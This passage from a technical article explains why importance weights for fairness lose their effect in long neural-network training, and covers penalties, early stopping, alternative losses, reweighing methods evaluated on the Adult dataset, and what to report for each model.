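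In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Byrd and Lipton trained image networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test photographs the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the number had no clear relation to the weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave an individual photograph the same label (after a vote over nine runs for each weighting), compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting values.

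Byrd and Lipton got a similar result when they used a different training algorithm and when they gave 5% of the training photographs the wrong label. The result also held for BERT, a language model they trained to recognise paraphrases. With extreme weights, BERT needed more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, whereas people usually train it for three or four. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore stop long before the effect of the weights has faded.

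An example with two applicants shows the mechanism. An employer rejected an applicant who works 20 hours a week and accepted one who works 40. The classifier gives an applicant with x hours the score a(x − b) and accepts positive scores, so b is the boundary and a is the steepness. Let the accepted applicant have a weight of 9, and let the loss be e^(−z), where z is the score for the accepted applicant and minus the score for the rejected one. Log loss behaves in almost the same way when predictions are confident and correct. The total is

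9·e^(−a(40 − b)) + e^(−a(b − 20)).

For a given steepness, setting the slope with respect to b to zero gives the best boundary:

b = 30 − ln 9 / (2a).

The weight moves the boundary away from the midpoint of 30 hours, but the boundary moves back toward the midpoint as the slope a grows. Training keeps increasing a because, once the classifier separates the two applicants, a steeper score always lowers the loss.

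| Steepness a | Boundary with the loss e^(−z) | Boundary with the loss 1/z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24.5 hours | 25 hours |
| 0.5 | 27.8 hours | 25 hours |
| 2 | 29.5 hours | 25 hours |
| 10 | 29.9 hours | 25 hours |

In the limit, the boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest record on either side, which is called the maximum-margin solution. Weights do not change this boundary, because a weight of 9 is equivalent to nine copies of the record, and copies at the same point do not change which records are nearest (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*).

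Deleting records can have a lasting effect, unlike giving them larger weights. If the nearest accepted applicant is deleted and the next one works 50 hours, the midpoint moves to 35. Byrd and Lipton found that removing photographs of one class had a lasting effect on the network's predictions, and that weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. FAIR and FairWASP remove records by giving them zero weight, and the effect of this should last, while the effect of FairWASP's duplicates should fade like that of any other large weight.

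### Theory for fixed and changing weights

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved the result for linear models in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. If a linear boundary can separate the data, gradient descent approaches the same maximum-margin direction for any weights between 1/M and M, for some fixed M, and the weights affect only the speed. The proven bound on the remaining distance after t steps is proportional to 1/ln t, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound. For neural networks, Xu and colleagues show that the best margin also doesn't depend on the weights, as long as any penalty on large parameters is vanishingly small.

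The weights keep their influence if no boundary separates the classes. This is usually the case for small models trained on Adult or COMPAS, because people with similar records have different outcomes. Fading influence is a greater concern for large networks trained on photographs or text. Zhao and colleagues' plot of their hat classifier covers only about 300 training steps, so it doesn't show how longer training would affect the small parity gaps.

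*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that training with adversarial weights can produce the same model as ordinary unweighted training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM), even though the weights change during training. In a linear model with squared loss, every training step adds a weighted sum of the records' feature vectors to the parameters. If there are more parameters than records and the vectors are linearly independent, only one set of parameters that such steps can reach fits every record exactly. Training that reaches an exact fit therefore ends with those parameters, whatever weights it used along the way.

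Zhai and colleagues trained a model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits. Equal weights, fixed weights and weights that kept increasing for the worst-off group all led to the same parameters. They extend the result to very wide neural networks, as long as each weight settles at a positive value and the learning rate is small. ARL gives every record at least half the average weight, so its weights would meet the condition on weights if they settled. Many of FAIR's weights go to zero, so they would not meet it.

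Xu and colleagues trained a weighting model together with the classifier to minimise the same loss, with weights bounded away from zero. The weights at first varied with how difficult each record was, but later converged to a constant, which left the data effectively unweighted. In *LiLAW*, Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) adjust three weighting parameters after each training batch, using a batch of validation data instead of the training loss. They report improved fairness on Adult.

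### Penalties, early stopping and a different loss

The formula for the boundary implies that the weights keep their effect if the steepness stops growing. An L2 penalty, which adds the sum of squared parameters to the loss, stops this growth, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the weights' influence. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not limit the size of the parameters and did not restore the weights' influence. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also preserved some influence, for reasons that remain unclear.

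The strength of the penalty determines how much the weights matter, and Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose it. Zhai and colleagues prove for squared loss that the penalty must be large enough to significantly worsen the fit to the training data, or the model will end up close to one trained without weights.

Stopping early also keeps the steepness low. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) show that weights help a network learn rare classes earlier in training. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to distinguish the two common digits by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other at step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

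Their simplified model gives the delay as a formula. Let R be the ratio of common to rare examples, and measure the delay between the first and last distinctions as a multiple of the time needed for the first. It is

√R − 1 without weights, and √2 · √(R + 1) / (√R + 1) − 1 with weights,

where the weights are inversely proportional to the square root of a class's frequency. For R = 10, the delay falls from 2.16 to 0.13. Without weights it grows indefinitely with R, but with weights it never exceeds 0.41. Both versions finish in the same state, so the benefit exists only for someone who stops in between. The analysis uses squared loss and concerns rare classes, not protected groups. A similar delay for a rare combination of group and label seems likely, but the paper does not test it.

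Wang and colleagues change the loss instead. They attribute the problem to the usual losses shrinking exponentially as a correct prediction becomes more confident. Their replacement shrinks like 1/z^α, where z measures that confidence and α is a positive number. In the example with two applicants and α = 1, making the score steeper multiplies both terms of the total loss by the same factor, so the boundary stays at 25 hours. For linear models, they prove that the final direction of the parameters depends on the weights.

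They also trained neural networks until every training record was classified correctly. One task was to distinguish cats from dogs using training data with ten times as many cats. The other was to recognise hair colour in a CelebA sample whose smallest combination of sex and hair colour had 33 photographs. In both tasks, the new loss gave higher accuracy than weighted log loss on balanced test data, by up to 9 percentage points. Raising the weights to a power above 1 increased accuracy further, although it also lowers the effective sample size.

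Early stopping made the ordinary loss much more competitive. The new loss was still better on cats and dogs, and about as good or better on hair colour. Discarding records from the larger groups also worked well. These tests measure accuracy, not parity or error-rate gaps, and the weights came from known group or class sizes. Whether the new loss would preserve the effect of adversarial weights is untested.

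The easiest safeguard is to save the model at intervals during training and choose a version by comparing each group's error rates on validation data. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because it can keep improving while the effect of the weights fades.

### Fairness on people outside the training data

Even when the weights change the rule, a gap that is close to zero on the training data may be larger on new people. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing* that giving everyone in a group the same weight leaves many people close to the decision boundary, where small differences between training and test data can change the prediction.

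The method repeatedly adjusts a weight for each combination of group and label, based on the classifier's current predictions. Within each combination, it multiplies a record's weight by exp(−ηφ), where φ is the distance between the record's predicted probability and the threshold and η is a setting, so the records closest to the threshold get the most weight. The table shows the gap in true positive rates between men and women on Adult.

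| Method | Gap on training data (points) | Gap on test data (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without weights | 9.32 | 9.13 |
| FairBatch (changes how often each group appears in a batch) | 0.37 | 2.18 |
| Label bias correction (adjusts group weights repeatedly) | 0.01 | 1.19 |
| FairMixup (trains on blends of records from both groups) | 0.74 | 1.01 |
| Adaptive priority reweighing | 0.02 | 0.08 |

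The last figure, a gap of 0.08, is probably due in part to the particular records in the test set, and another sample of people would show a larger gap. The standard Adult test file contains only about 590 women who earn more than $50,000. If a classifier correctly identifies 60% of them, that rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so even a perfectly fair classifier would typically show a gap of a point or two. Most of the other methods have gaps within this range.

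The method also lowers accuracy under stricter fairness measures. When Hu and colleagues used it to try to equalise both error rates on the Adult dataset, the larger of the two gaps fell to 0.87 points, but accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.5%.

In the same paper, Kamiran and Calders' weights cut the parity gap on Adult from 16.3 to 8.0 points but widened the gap in true positive rates from 9.1 to 15.0. The log-odds shift may explain the wider gap. About 11% of the women and 30% of the men in Adult are high earners, so the weights multiply women's odds by about 2.6 and men's by about 0.7. This may well have raised women's true positive rate far above men's, but the paper reports only the size of the gap, not which group had the higher rate. On COMPAS, the weights narrowed the gap in true positive rates from 23.9 to 15.7 points.

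Saini and colleagues retrain a model with every set of weights that their genetic algorithm evaluated, then select the best trade-offs by the models' scores on the test data. The best of about 1,000 models will score better on that data than on data from new people. A third set of records, used only once at the end, would give a more accurate estimate of how well the selected models perform.

### Learners that respond differently or ignore weights

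A method that works with one model may do little for another. Hu and colleagues applied their method to seven models and measured the larger of the two error-rate gaps. On Adult, the gap fell from between 8 and 9 points to below 1 for logistic regression and two kinds of boosted trees. For two image networks that predict sex from a photograph, with race as the protected attribute, it fell only from about 9 points to 6. For two language models that predict emotions, it fell from about 30 points to 8. The method computed new weights for each model, so the experiment does not show whether weights learned for one model help another. Tests of the causal method used the same weights for four classifiers but measured only accuracy.

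*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) tested weights based on group and label in 16 simulated settings. Predictive performance fell in every setting when the classifiers learned from a complete dataset, but stayed close to the unweighted baseline when they learned from a stream of records. In both cases, fairness improved slightly in most settings.

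Some algorithms don't use weights. A standard nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, takes a vote among the most similar training records, so it has no loss to weight. Ionescu and colleagues cite a study in which Kamiran and Calders' weights made a decision tree fairer but not a nearest-neighbour classifier. Sampling records in proportion to their weights can get around this.

Software can also drop the weights without warning, for example when one step in a pipeline fails to pass them on. A quick test is to give every record with the favourable label a weight close to zero. If the classifier still predicts that label about as often as before, the weights are not reaching it.

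### What to report for each model

The measurements should come from unweighted people who played no part in choosing the weights or the model:

- **An unweighted baseline.** Train the same learner on the same records with equal weights. Without this comparison, nobody would notice that the weights created the decision tree's gap of 4.3 points.
- **Error rates for each group, before and after weighting.** Give the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the share of positive predictions for each group, not only the gaps. Converting the changes into people per 10,000 makes it clear who gains and who loses.
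- **Results for several learners.** Include at least one that had no role in finding the weights, and for neural networks give the number of training passes and the strength of any penalty.
- **The number of cases behind each rate, with a margin of error.** Repeat the comparison over several random splits.

For a small group, the other items are hard to interpret without the last one. In each simulated test set of 3,000 people, the higher-prevalence minority had about 600 members and 81 cases. Its false negative rate rose by 6.1 points, which meant five more missed cases, and the rate had a margin of error of about 10 points. Ionescu and colleagues measured the harm precisely by repeating the simulation 3,000 times, but a hospital with one test set of this size could easily miss it.
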